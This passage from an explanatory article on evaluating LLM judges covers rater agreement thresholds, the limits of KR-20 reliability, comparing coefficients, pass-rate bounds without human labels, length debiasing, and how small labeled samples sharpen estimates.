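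Passing the test means little if the raters hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human raters' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge that follows the majority can also pass while ignoring a minority with a consistent view, such as Examiner A in the Thai bar exam. If the raters belong to known groups, researchers can run the test separately for each group.

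### Reliability coefficients that describe the texts

Some statistics seem to measure a judge without any human labels. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures how far the items on a pass-or-fail checklist rise and fall together:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/σ²)

K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of texts that pass item j, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. If the texts are equally good and their items pass or fail independently, σ² is close to the sum above it in the formula, so KR-20 is close to 0 even if every verdict is correct.

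Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers from statements whose correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 of them against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

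The coefficient can also stay about the same when a judge makes twice as many errors. It was 0.45 in one simulation with 10% errors and 0.46 in another with 20% errors and more varied answers. Zhu found that Choi and colleagues had interpreted a related reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, although that figure also depends on how varied the texts are. Error rates were far more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present, which shows that it is too lenient a judge.

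A judge's result can't be compared with human reliability unless both use the same coefficient and the same number of raters. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), the same grades had a reliability of 0.57 for one annotator and 0.80 for the average of a panel. On a yes-or-no question that annotators rarely answered "yes", kappa was 0.41, while Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.85.

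### A new task with an instruction but no labels

Without human labels, a pass rate is compatible with a wide range of true rates. Suppose a judge accepts 62% of a new kind of leaflet, and the team assumes only that it accepts 80% to 95% of good leaflets and 10% to 40% of bad ones. The share of good leaflets could then be anywhere from 40% to 74%. Collecting more judge scores or repeating them won't narrow this range.

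Correcting for suspected biases can make the scores worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that longer summaries on SummEval received higher human scores (a correlation of 0.79), so correcting for length made it harder to find the best summaries. The correction helped on LLMBar, where length doesn't indicate quality, but a team without human judgments can't tell which of the two datasets its own data resembles.

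The team can still test the judge's sensitivity and invariance with edited texts, or create texts with known faults, as Zhu did. These tests can rule out a bad judge. But a judge that catches 95% of deliberately altered doses may catch far fewer of the errors a system makes in its own fluent prose.

Labeling even 100 random leaflets from each system would help a great deal. If 60% are good, the labels alone have a margin of error of 9.6 points, and adding scores from a judge as accurate as the one in the first example would reduce this to 6.8. If three people label the same leaflets, the team can also test whether the judge could replace one of them.

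These labels are valid only for the instruction the raters followed. If the hospital asks for leaflets that a child can understand, the doctors' earlier verdicts don't show how often the judge will be wrong under the new standard. Until people have read some of the new leaflets, the hospital can use the judge to choose which ones they read first, and should report the pass rate as the share the judge accepted.
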